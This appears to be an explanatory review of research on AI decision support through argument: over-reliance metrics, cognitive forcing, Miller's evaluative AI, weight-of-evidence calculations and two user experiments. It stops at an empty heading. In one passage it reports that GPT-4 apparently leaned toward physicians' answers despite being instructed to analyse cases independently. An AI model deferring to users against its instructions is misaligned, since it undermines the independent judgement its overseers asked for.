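# AI decision support through argument: contesting an AI's evidence and hypotheses, and AI devil's advocates

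## Why a recommendation with an explanation is often not enough

A decision support system is software that informs a person's decision. Hospitals use these systems for diagnosis, banks use them to assess loan applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most systems recommend one answer, usually with an explanation, and the user accepts or rejects the recommendation. A smaller line of research builds systems that support decisions through argument. Some present the evidence for and against each possible answer. Others show the user's reasoning beside the machine's, let the user correct the machine's evidence, or generate objections to a recommendation or to a group's majority view.

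Suppose a radiologist is reading a liver scan, and an AI system proposes hepatic echinococcosis, a parasitic infection that forms cysts. Its explanation cites small cysts inside a larger one and the fact that the patient keeps sheep. The radiologist can agree or disagree, and she can check the explanation against the scan. If she sees only a single cyst, she has good reason for doubt. But she cannot find out how well the same findings support another diagnosis, such as a bacterial abscess, because the explanation covers only the answer the system selected. She also cannot remove the misread finding and see whether the system would still propose the same diagnosis.

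The details of that case are invented, but 101 US radiologists faced nearly the same situation in a study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the study appeared. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and able to read and write arguments in ordinary language. Its output was either a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

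When the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was wrong too. With the bare diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. These results suggest that naming several possibilities is not enough to keep a doctor's mind open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may create an illusion of completeness.

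Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses only 30% of the time. They were more accurate than the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points and than the group with the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Some of this advantage probably comes from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning, against 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the top of the ranked list. In cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the researchers found no significant benefit from the step-by-step version.

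Explanations sometimes help, and recommendations often do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless lesions cleared) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, although 20 of the 76 got worse. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI suggestions raised physicians' top-three diagnostic accuracy from 65% to 75%. The problem is wrong advice, and whether an explanation helps people reject it seems to depend a lot on how easy the explanation is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort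 than solving the task unaided. A radiologist who has to reread the whole scan to verify an explanation saves no work, so she may well skip the check.

### Measuring reliance

Two kinds of mistake matter here, and each has its own rate:

- Over-reliance = (cases where the AI is wrong and the user gives the AI's answer) ÷ (cases where the AI is wrong)
- Under-reliance = (cases where the AI is right and the user gives a different answer) ÷ (cases where the AI is right)

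Suppose the radiologist reads 100 scans and the AI is right on 80. She repeats 12 of the AI's 20 wrong diagnoses, so her over-reliance is 60%. She departs from 8 of its 80 right ones, so her under-reliance is 10%. The two percentages have different denominators, which is easy to forget when a paper reports them side by side.

Even specialists can rely far too heavily on AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated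 the AI and chose its error rate, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a hospital's system misleads its staff.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes over-reliance much as above, but its formula depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. This makes no difference when there are two options, but when there are three, a user who rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks another wrong one counts as over-reliant, even though she did not follow the AI.

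A deeper problem is that a user can agree with the AI without being influenced by it. The radiologist might have made 5 of her 12 mistakes without the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged only the final answer. Ten others also recorded the user's first answer and, where it conflicted with the AI's, measured how often users switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The review's appendix also defines over-reliance differently, as the number of right first answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. If the radiologist first disagreed with the AI on 30 scans and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones because of its advice, that formula gives 23% where the earlier one gave 60%,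 so comparing percentages from different papers requires checking their denominators.

None of these measures registers how sure the user was. For that, researchers use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and what turned out true:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, cᵢ is the probability the user assigns to her answer in case i being right, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. An answer given with 50% confidence adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. A design can therefore improve the Brier score without changing any answers, by making people less sure of the ones they get wrong.

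### Who answers first, and cognitive forcing

One response to over-reliance is to keep the same recommendation but change when the user sees it. In an AI-first workflow, the user sees the AI's answer before deciding, while in a human-first workflow she commits to a provisional answer first. Seeing the AI's answer first can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever one saw first. Committing first can instead make the user too reluctant to change her own answer. Le and colleagues point to studies in which radiologists who had already made up their minds were less inclined to use advice that was more accurate than their own judgment.

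*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared the two orders, with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. On a score that covered diagnoses, evidence and next steps, the AI-first group averaged 85% and the human-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human-first physicians had scored 75% before they saw the AI's output. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, although the worry about anchoring was that it would do worse. This may be because anchoring on good advice does little harm, and the model alone scored 87% in the paper's results (90% in its abstract). The model may also have anchored on the physicians. In the transcripts, its analysis appeared to lean towards their answers, although the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently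 before considering them.

Human-first workflows are one kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the AI's answer, or without it. Le and colleagues list four versions, in which the user must request the recommendation, answer first and then update, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation to appear, or work from the explanation alone. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

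Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI-written plans. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. After correction for multiple comparisons, that was the only significant difference, and none of the exercises did significantly better than the control. The abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports. The assumptions group also had the highest raw accuracy, but in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences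 between participants and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the control group.

From my reading of this literature, cognitive forcing still has unsolved problems. Even when it works, it changes only how closely people examine the AI's answer.

### What a system can do with an argument

An argument consists of a claim, evidence, and the links between them. In the liver case, the claim is that the patient has echinococcosis. The small cysts are evidence that supports the claim, meaning that they make it more credible. A high fever might attack the claim, since fever fits an abscess better. One can also attack the evidence, for example by arguing that the "small cysts" may be an artefact of the scanner. A typical recommendation with an explanation contains only one claim and its supports, so the user has to think of the attacks.

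Software can do four rather different things with this material.

- It can display arguments. Evaluative AI, Tim Miller's proposal that a system should give evidence for and against hypotheses (the possible answers) and not one recommendation, is a design of this kind.
- It can compare arguments. The radiologist enters her own reasons, and the system marks where they part from the machine's.
- It can let the user change them. She deletes the misread finding or lowers its weight, and the system recalculates. To contest a system, in this sense, is to object to a particular part of its reasoning in a way that can change its output.
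- It can argue against someone, as a devil's advocate assigned to oppose a position whether or not it is wrong.

Only the third of these lets the user's objection directly affect the machine's answer, and the reliance measures do not show whether the new answer is better or only different. There is little evidence on this question. Raees and Papangelis list the user's ability to contest or change AI advice among the topics that reliance research has under-explored.

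### A break-even test

Any design that makes people more sceptical of wrong advice is likely to make them somewhat more sceptical of right advice too. Whether such a design helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate. Over-reliance can occur only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *a*, and under-reliance only when it is right. The share of all cases that end in a reliance error is therefore

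*E* = (1 − *a*)*O* + *aU*

Now suppose a new design cuts over-reliance by *d* percentage points and raises under-reliance by *e* points. The new share is

(1 − *a*)(*O* − *d*) + *a*(*U* + *e*) = *E* − (1 − *a*)*d* + *ae*

Reliance errors fall only if (1 − *a*)*d* > *ae*, which means *d* must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *e*. The table applies this condition to a design that looks excellent, with *d* = 20 and *e* = 5.

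| AI is right | *d* must exceed | Change in reliance errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × *e* | −7.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 × *e* | −2.5 |
| 80% | 4 × *e* | 0 |
| 90% | 9 × *e* | +2.5 |
| 95% | 19 × *e* | +3.75 |

At 90% accuracy the same design does harm, because there are nine right answers to reject for every wrong one.

The test treats both errors as equally harmful. If following a wrong diagnosis does three times the damage of rejecting a right one, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by three. The test also counts only reliance errors. With two possible answers, every error is a reliance error, but with more than two, a doctor can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and still settle on another wrong one.

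The biggest assumption is that *d* and *e* do not change with *a*. If they do, the figures from an experiment do not apply to a more accurate system. This assumption may be wrong, because people who see one wrong answer in fifty probably watch less closely than people who see one in three, and the mistakes that a better model still makes may be harder to spot. Experiments tend to use a lot of wrong advice, since otherwise there would be little over-reliance to measure. The advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms in Dratsch's study and for three of the five tasks in Ghosh and colleagues' study. Often the test cannot be run, because many experiments do not report both kinds of error. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

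## Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Cognitive forcing changes how or when the user sees the AI's recommendation, while evaluative AI removes the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces evaluative AI with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgement in the past. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never tells you what to choose. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

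Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions shows how this could look on a screen. It covers seven diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. Suppose a dermatologist selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The display lists the lesion's colour, its position on the patient's back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. It lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and a recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then look at the evidence on melanoma, and she makes the final diagnosis.

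### Miller's argument

Miller argues that people engage too little with recommendations and explanations, that recommendations take control away from them, and that people naturally decide by forming and testing hypotheses. He concludes that decision support should follow this process.

The claim about engagement rests mostly on experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina, in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Miller also cites evidence that people who do read explanations can become overconfident, even when the explanations contain no useful information. In a study of his own, many expert board-game players ignored an AI assistant's advice and its explanations. He acknowledges that some experiments had better results and the discouraging ones generally tested ordinary volunteers with little at stake.

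Even if the claim is true, it seems to count against Miller's own proposal, since people who skip one explanation because reading it takes effort would probably not read the evidence on three hypotheses. Miller raises this objection and answers that evaluative AI gives users more control and follows a process that comes naturally to them, so his answer depends entirely on his other two premises.

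Miller uses "control" to mean that the user chooses which options to examine, whereas an explanation usually makes the case only for the system's own answer. This complaint about explanations is fair, but more control may not lead to better decisions, because a user who is right less often than the system may use that freedom to make more mistakes. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale, and that Bluster can be useful when little is at stake or time is short.

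Evaluative AI also gives the user less control than it appears to. The system still selects the findings, and it may select the hypotheses too. If Miller's prototype filters out the right diagnosis, a dermatologist who trusts the filter will probably never ask about it. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) offers a partial remedy, letting users add their own hypotheses and exclude those that seem irrelevant. But users can often work out what the system would have recommended by looking for the hypothesis with the most evidence in its favour. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, go further and propose that the system rank all the hypotheses. They regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but the top hypothesis will look a lot like a recommendation. GPT-4's ranked lists did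 not stop radiologists from following a wrong top diagnosis.

Miller's account of how people decide draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's description of abductive reasoning, in which someone notices a surprising fact, thinks of hypotheses that might explain it, judges how plausible they are, settles on one, and reopens the question if new evidence turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found a similar process in studies of expert decision makers, who use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then search for evidence on each in turn. Miller thinks decision aids should use this intuition, and he cites a study of gastroenterology diagnoses in which intuition did significantly better than deliberate hypothesis testing.

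That last result is awkward for him, since deliberate testing is what evaluative AI asks users to do. Another of his sources, Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents, is more helpful. Residents who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from residents who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people the evidence against their favourite hypothesis, but a weaker reason to lay out all the hypotheses side by side. Novices are a further difficulty, because a medical student may have no good hypothesis to start from. A system that names the likely diagnosis could help her more than one that waits for her to suggest it.

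Effort is a problem for the final step, from how people think to how systems should support them. Miller doubts that evaluative AI will reduce users' mental load. Participants in Buçinca's experiments liked the most effective designs least, and Miller expects the same with evaluative AI, with people choosing less work and getting worse results. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes the same concession. Miller thinks the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are at least moderate, the decision is infrequent, there is time to explore, and a human is accountable for the outcome. The work of a radiologist with a hundred scans to read may meet only some of these conditions.

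Miller's argument seems to support showing counter-evidence more strongly than it supports withholding the recommendation. A system could name its preferred answer and still show the evidence against it. His definition leaves some room for this, since he says that evaluative AI does not "necessarily" provide recommendations. Experiments can test which combination helps people most, and the next section covers those.

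### Weight of evidence

Miller's paper sets out a framework and leaves open how a system should find the evidence. According to Yin and colleagues, researchers have tried only a handful of approaches so far. In one, a large language model writes the evidence for and against in conversation. Another, by Le and colleagues, calculates how strongly each finding supports or opposes each hypothesis, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

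woe(*h* : *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *x* is a finding, and P(*x* | *h*) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, which statisticians call the likelihood. A finding with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with a weight of zero makes no difference. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so a finding that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true has a weight of ln 2 = +0.69, and one that is half as likely has a weight of −0.69.

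The idea goes back to Peirce, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Its main attraction is a simple form of Bayes' rule. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

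log odds after the finding = log odds before the finding + weight of evidence

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it. A fever doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. The fever is evidence for flu, although the patient probably doesn't have it.

Good proved that, apart from the choice of units, only one measure has all three of the following properties:

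- It depends only on the two likelihoods.
- Together with the initial probability, it is enough to calculate the new one.
- It adds up across several pieces of evidence.

These goals are sensible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that people will understand the result. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave a tutorial to ten machine-learning practitioners, seven struggled with the initial probabilities, and most eventually ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer later questions that depended on those probabilities, perhaps by reading other figures on the display. Some also confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

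To make the numbers easier to read, the same researchers put them on a seven-step scale from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". When there are many findings, they suggest showing only those with large weights, and they quote Good's rule of thumb of a cut-off at 2. In natural logarithms, a weight of 2 means the finding is more than seven times as likely under one hypothesis as under the alternative. A cut-off keeps the display short, but it can hide several moderate findings that together matter a lot.

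### Three diagnoses and two findings

Suppose a patient has diagnosis A, B or C, all equally likely at first, and a doctor makes two findings. The likelihoods in the table are invented.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of finding 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of finding 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight of finding 1 | +0.22 | +0.85 | −1.79 |
| Weight of finding 2 | −1.61 | +0.88 | +0.13 |
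| Sum of the weights | −1.39 | +1.72 | −1.66 |
| Exact weight of both findings | −1.53 | +2.23 | −1.77 |

If the patient has diagnosis A, the likelihood of finding 1 is 0.5. If she doesn't, she is equally likely to have B or C, so the likelihood is the average of 0.7 and 0.1, which is 0.4. The weight of finding 1 for A is therefore ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.22, and the weight of finding 2 is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. An evaluative system would show the doctor that finding 1 is weak evidence for A, finding 2 is strong evidence against A, and both findings support B.

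Le and colleagues add up the weights for each hypothesis. They note that when all the hypotheses are equally likely at first, the system can choose the one with the highest total, here B. Their implementation assumes that the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. For example, it assumes that among patients with A, those with finding 1 are just as likely as the rest to have finding 2.

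This assumption makes the sum exact when there are only two hypotheses, but generally not when there are three, because "not A" is then a mixture of B and C. A patient who has finding 1 but not diagnosis A most likely has B, and B also makes finding 2 more likely than C does. The two findings therefore tend to occur together among patients without A, even though they are independent among patients with B and among patients with C. To account for this, the exact calculation uses the likelihood of both findings together, which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 under A, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 under B, and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 under C. The average for B and C is 0.23, so the exact weight for A is ln(0.05/0.23) = −1.53, compared with −1.39 from the sum.

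The difference hardly matters for A but is bigger for B, where the sum implies a probability of 74% and the true figure is 82%. The three probabilities implied by the sums add up to only 93%.

The sums can even put the hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose finding 1 has likelihoods of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under A, B and C, and finding 2 has likelihoods of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. A system that chose the highest total would choose A, at +0.04 against −0.41 for B, although B would be the most probable diagnosis, at 40% against 35% for A.

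The error also occurs with other numbers. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, considered three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and findings that are independent of one another both when a given hypothesis is true and when it is false. He proved that at most one of these findings can change the probability of any given hypothesis. So when several findings bear on the same diagnosis, as they ordinarily do, the simple sums can't all be exact.

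One solution is to compare the hypotheses in pairs. The weight of finding 1 for A against B is ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34, and the weight of finding 2 is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. The total of −2.13 is exact, because neither A nor B is a mixture of hypotheses. Alternatively, the system can calculate the weight of each finding given the findings before it, as the general formula of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues does. Given finding 1, finding 2 has a weight of −1.75 for A, and adding finding 1's weight of +0.22 gives the correct total of −1.53. But the weights then depend on the order of the findings. If the system starts with finding 2, the weight of finding 1 falls from +0.22 to +0.08, which may puzzle a doctor who thinks of the weight as a property of the finding.

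The mixture also makes individual weights harder to interpret. Finding 1 is more likely under B than under A, and it counts in favour of A only because it is so unlikely under C. If B were nine times as common as C, the likelihood of the finding without A would rise to 0.64 and its weight for A would be −0.25, so it would count against A.

This gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows, since "not flu" could cover thousands of diseases. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest narrowing the options in steps. Their system might first show why the evidence favours viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favours flu over other viral diseases. Seven of the ten practitioners in their study correctly answered questions that required these stepwise explanations.

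### Discounting a finding

A finding can have a large weight and still be irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which a model might treat as strong evidence although a clinician knows that she should ignore it. They therefore multiply each weight by an importance factor, γ:

total for *h* = Σ γᵢ × woe(*h* : *xᵢ*)

A factor of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, 0.5 halves it, and 0 removes the finding. Suppose the doctor in the three-diagnosis example suspects that finding 2 comes from a faulty test. If she sets its factor to 0, the total for A rises from −1.39 to +0.22. If she half trusts the test and sets the factor to 0.5, the total is −0.58.

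Removing a finding is different from correcting it. With finding 2 removed, B is still the most probable diagnosis, at 54% against 38% for A. If a second test showed that finding 2 was absent, its absence would be evidence too, with likelihoods of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 under the three diagnoses, and A would lead with 57%. A radiologist who sees one large cyst where the AI reported several small ones needs to correct the finding, and a factor of 0 would only remove it.

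The factor could also help with findings that largely repeat each other. If two tests measure the same thing, a user could halve the weight of each to avoid counting the same evidence twice. But the paper leaves the values to the expert's judgement, and it treats the factor mainly as a description of what a decision maker does in her head. The formula would not prevent a doctor who is attached to A from dismissing finding 2 simply because it counts against A.

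### How the weights differ from SHAP scores

Many AI explanations already assign positive and negative numbers to the features of a case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. SHAP divides the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction fairly among the features (*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, 2019). The rule for this division comes from game theory, where it determines each player's share of a joint payout.

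SHAP measures how far a finding moved the model's output, while the weight of evidence measures how much more likely the finding is under the hypothesis than under the alternatives. Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient has a fever, and it estimates the probability of flu correctly. At a clinic where 10% of patients have flu, a fever raises the estimate to 18%, so its SHAP score is about +8 percentage points. At a clinic where half the patients have flu, a fever raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, and the score is +17 points. The weight of evidence is +0.69 at both clinics, because a fever is twice as likely with flu as without it.

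Weights of evidence and SHAP scores can both be positive or negative, and one can calculate SHAP scores for every diagnosis, so a display of pros and cons could use either. For some simple models, the two are equivalent. With three or more hypotheses, the weight of evidence also depends partly on initial probabilities, as the change in finding 1's weight for A showed. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do not claim that either kind of explanation is better in general.

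Calculating weights of evidence requires the likelihood of each finding under each hypothesis, but many models go straight from the findings to a probability for each answer and never calculate these likelihoods. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues deal with this by fitting a second model to the first one's predictions. Because they use the predictions rather than the true answers, the weights describe what the first model has learned, including its mistakes. A finding with a large weight may therefore be poor evidence in reality.

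### From pixels to concepts

Images are also a problem, because their likelihood is hard to estimate and a weight for each pixel would be useless to a doctor. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) solves this by calculating weights for visual concepts, such as a bluish-white veil over a lesion or irregular streaks.

The researchers start with a neural network trained to classify skin lesions. Just before the final layer, which outputs the diagnosis, one such network summarises the image in 2,048 numbers that people cannot interpret. A second method condenses these numbers into a small set of concepts. The researchers then replace the final layer with a weight-of-evidence model, which gives each concept a positive or negative weight for each of seven diagnoses.

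The tool has two versions. In both, the user uploads an image, selects a diagnosis and clicks "Run" to see the evidence for and against it. One version finds its concepts automatically, so they have no names. The user sees "Feature 3" marked on the lesion, next to five training images with the same feature, and has to work out what they have in common. This could reveal a pattern that no one has labelled, but it gives the user more work. The other version has 12 named concepts, including the veil and the streaks. The researchers trained a detector for each one on 50 images with the concept and 50 without.

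Making the system readable seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers tested it on 140 images using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best of three networks scored 80.3 out of 100 on its own, 80.6 with eight unnamed concepts and 79.5 with the named ones. With the other two networks, the named version scored about 3 and 4 points below the original, although the scores varied by more than that between runs. With the best network, five unnamed concepts scored 73, seven matched the original, and adding more did not help much.

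The researchers take these results to indicate that the evidence is accurate, but a model can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong evidence. The main dataset has no concept labels, so they trained the detectors on a different dataset and could not check the detectors' output against labels in the main one. Some of the concepts also overlap. "Regular pigmentation" and "irregular pigmentation" are close to opposites, so a model that treats them as independent probably counts some information twice. A dermatologist might notice such errors, but the researchers left expert evaluation to future work.

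## Does showing evidence instead of a recommendation improve decisions?

Only a few experiments have tested whether people decide better with evidence than with a recommendation, and the two most direct tests produced conflicting results. Le and colleagues found that evidence improved decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement, and the group whose system was closest to Miller's proposal had the worst average score.

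### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online, without requiring any knowledge of property, and asked each of them to judge whether 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, were in the low, medium or high price range. For each house, participants divided 100 points among the three ranges according to how likely they thought each one was. They saw six features of every house, and read in the instructions that construction quality, age and location mattered more than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning. Participants earned £4, plus a £2 bonus if they got at least nine houses right.

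By design, the model's predictions were right for six of the houses and wrong for the other six. In each group, the model had high confidence in three predictions and low confidence in three.

One group saw the model's answer and the weight of evidence each feature gave for it. A second group saw the same weights but not which price they referred to. This is a version of the cognitive forcing design that shows only an explanation. The third group never saw the model's answer, but could pick any of the three prices from a list and see the evidence for and against it.

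| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Right answers (calculated) | 54% | 52% | 61% |

The group with evidence on all three prices had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups, and the differences in time were negligible. Compared with the recommendation group, it over-relied on the AI much less and under-relied somewhat more, and both differences were significant. The group with unlabelled evidence is a weak comparison, because its members had to guess which price the weights supported. Many apparently gave up and judged the houses by their features.

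The last row of the table is calculated from the reliance rates and does not appear in the paper. Together, the two rates cover every wrong answer, and the model was right on half of the houses, so the overall share of wrong answers is the average of the two rates. By this calculation, replacing the recommendation with evidence added slightly less than one right answer in every 12.

The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the evidence was better than no help. Random guessing among three prices would be wrong two-thirds of the time on average. On the six houses that the model got wrong, the recommendation group was wrong 74% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the evidence group was wrong 53% of the time.

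The abstract's claim that evidence "increases decision accuracy" has better support from the share of right answers than from the Brier scores. A participant who gave every chosen answer a likelihood of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the average of any group. The formula also scores only the likelihood of the chosen answer, so it can rank people wrongly when there are three possible answers. Someone who guesses and gives each guess a one-in-three chance scores 0.222, while someone who is right 61% of the time and always states 61% scores 0.238, which is worse. The usual version for several answers adds up the squared errors for all of them. It gives the guesser 0.67 and the more accurate person a better score of 0.55, if she splits the remaining likelihood equally.

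The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Showing evidence cut over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. By the break-even test from the first section, this reduces errors only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. That threshold is calculated from the reported rates, and Le and colleagues did not test it. With a model that is right half the time, as in the experiment, the evidence design prevents about seven errors per 100 decisions. With one that is right 90% of the time, it would add about four. Both estimates assume that the reliance rates stay the same.

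### The income experiment

Kornowicz instead asked 375 people in Germany to read about four real people, one at a time, and estimate the probability that each earned more than the median income. The descriptions listed 20 characteristics, including age, part-time work, a university degree and satisfaction with life. Kornowicz offered a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

The experiment drew its cases from 20 people, and a simple statistical model was right about 15 of them. Kornowicz used SHAP scores to sort each person's characteristics into evidence for and against a high income. In a pretest, people had struggled with bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, so he added a summary that an LLM wrote from the scores.

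There were five groups, including one without AI. As Miller suggests, the fifth group could decide whether and when to see the evidence, using one button for each side.

| | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence always shown | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
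| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The model alone scored 0.178. Only the recommendation group did better on average, and the group with evidence on request came closest to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. The overall test found no significant difference between the five groups (p = 0.154), so the ranking could be due to chance. The best and worst groups differ by about three standard errors. That would look convincing if Kornowicz had planned to compare only those two, but the best and worst of five groups will often be far apart by chance. The experiment gives no sign that evidence on request helped, and does not rule out that it did harm.

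All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the groups without it. They did not report a significantly higher mental load, although Kornowicz had expected evaluative AI to be the most tiring.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is that the model was wrong about half the houses but only a quarter of the people. If the reliance rates from the house-price experiment held for a model that is right 75% of the time, showing evidence would prevent 0.2 errors per 100 decisions, which no experiment of this size could detect. So the two results may be compatible. However, Kornowicz did not report over-reliance and under-reliance, so we cannot check whether evidence also reduced the first and increased the second in that experiment.

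The recommendations also differed. The house-price model recommended a price range, with no indication of how sure it was. The income model recommended a probability, which was also what participants had to give. Anyone who copied it could expect to score about 0.178. Participants who saw only the evidence had to turn a list of pros and cons into a number, which is difficult even for specialists. The income experiment therefore compared evidence with a much more useful recommendation than the house-price experiment did.

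The number of hypotheses probably also matters. When there are only two answers, a reason to think that someone earns more than the median is also a reason to doubt that she earns less. Evaluative AI then shows the same evidence that would explain a recommendation, but without the recommendation. With three price ranges, the evidence group could see weights for two answers that the recommendation group never saw. Kornowicz suggests testing decisions with more than two options.

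A fourth possible explanation is that people have to ask for the evidence. In the income experiment, 57 of the 91 participants with buttons (63%) opened the evidence in every round. The average score was worse when people had to request the evidence (0.230) than when it was always on screen (0.185), as one would expect if some of them missed useful information. But the income and house-price designs differ less than the words "requested" and "shown" suggest, because the house-price participants saw one price range at a time and had to select the others.

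Finally, the income experiment was less sensitive than the house-price experiment. Each participant made only four estimates, so individual scores varied more than they did over 12 houses. Kornowicz also chose his sample size to detect a Cohen's *f* of 0.25. Cohen's *f* measures how far group averages differ relative to the spread within groups, and it is about 0.18 for the Brier scores in the house-price experiment. He could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Le and colleagues found, but low sensitivity would not explain why evidence on request came last.

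Kornowicz adds that his task was more objective and realistic than sorting houses into three price ranges. This may be true, but it is not clear why it would favour recommendations. The model's accuracy and the form of the recommendation seem to be the best explanations. Because the experiments differ in so many ways, only a new experiment that varied one factor at a time could settle the matter.

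### Evidence compared with a stated probability

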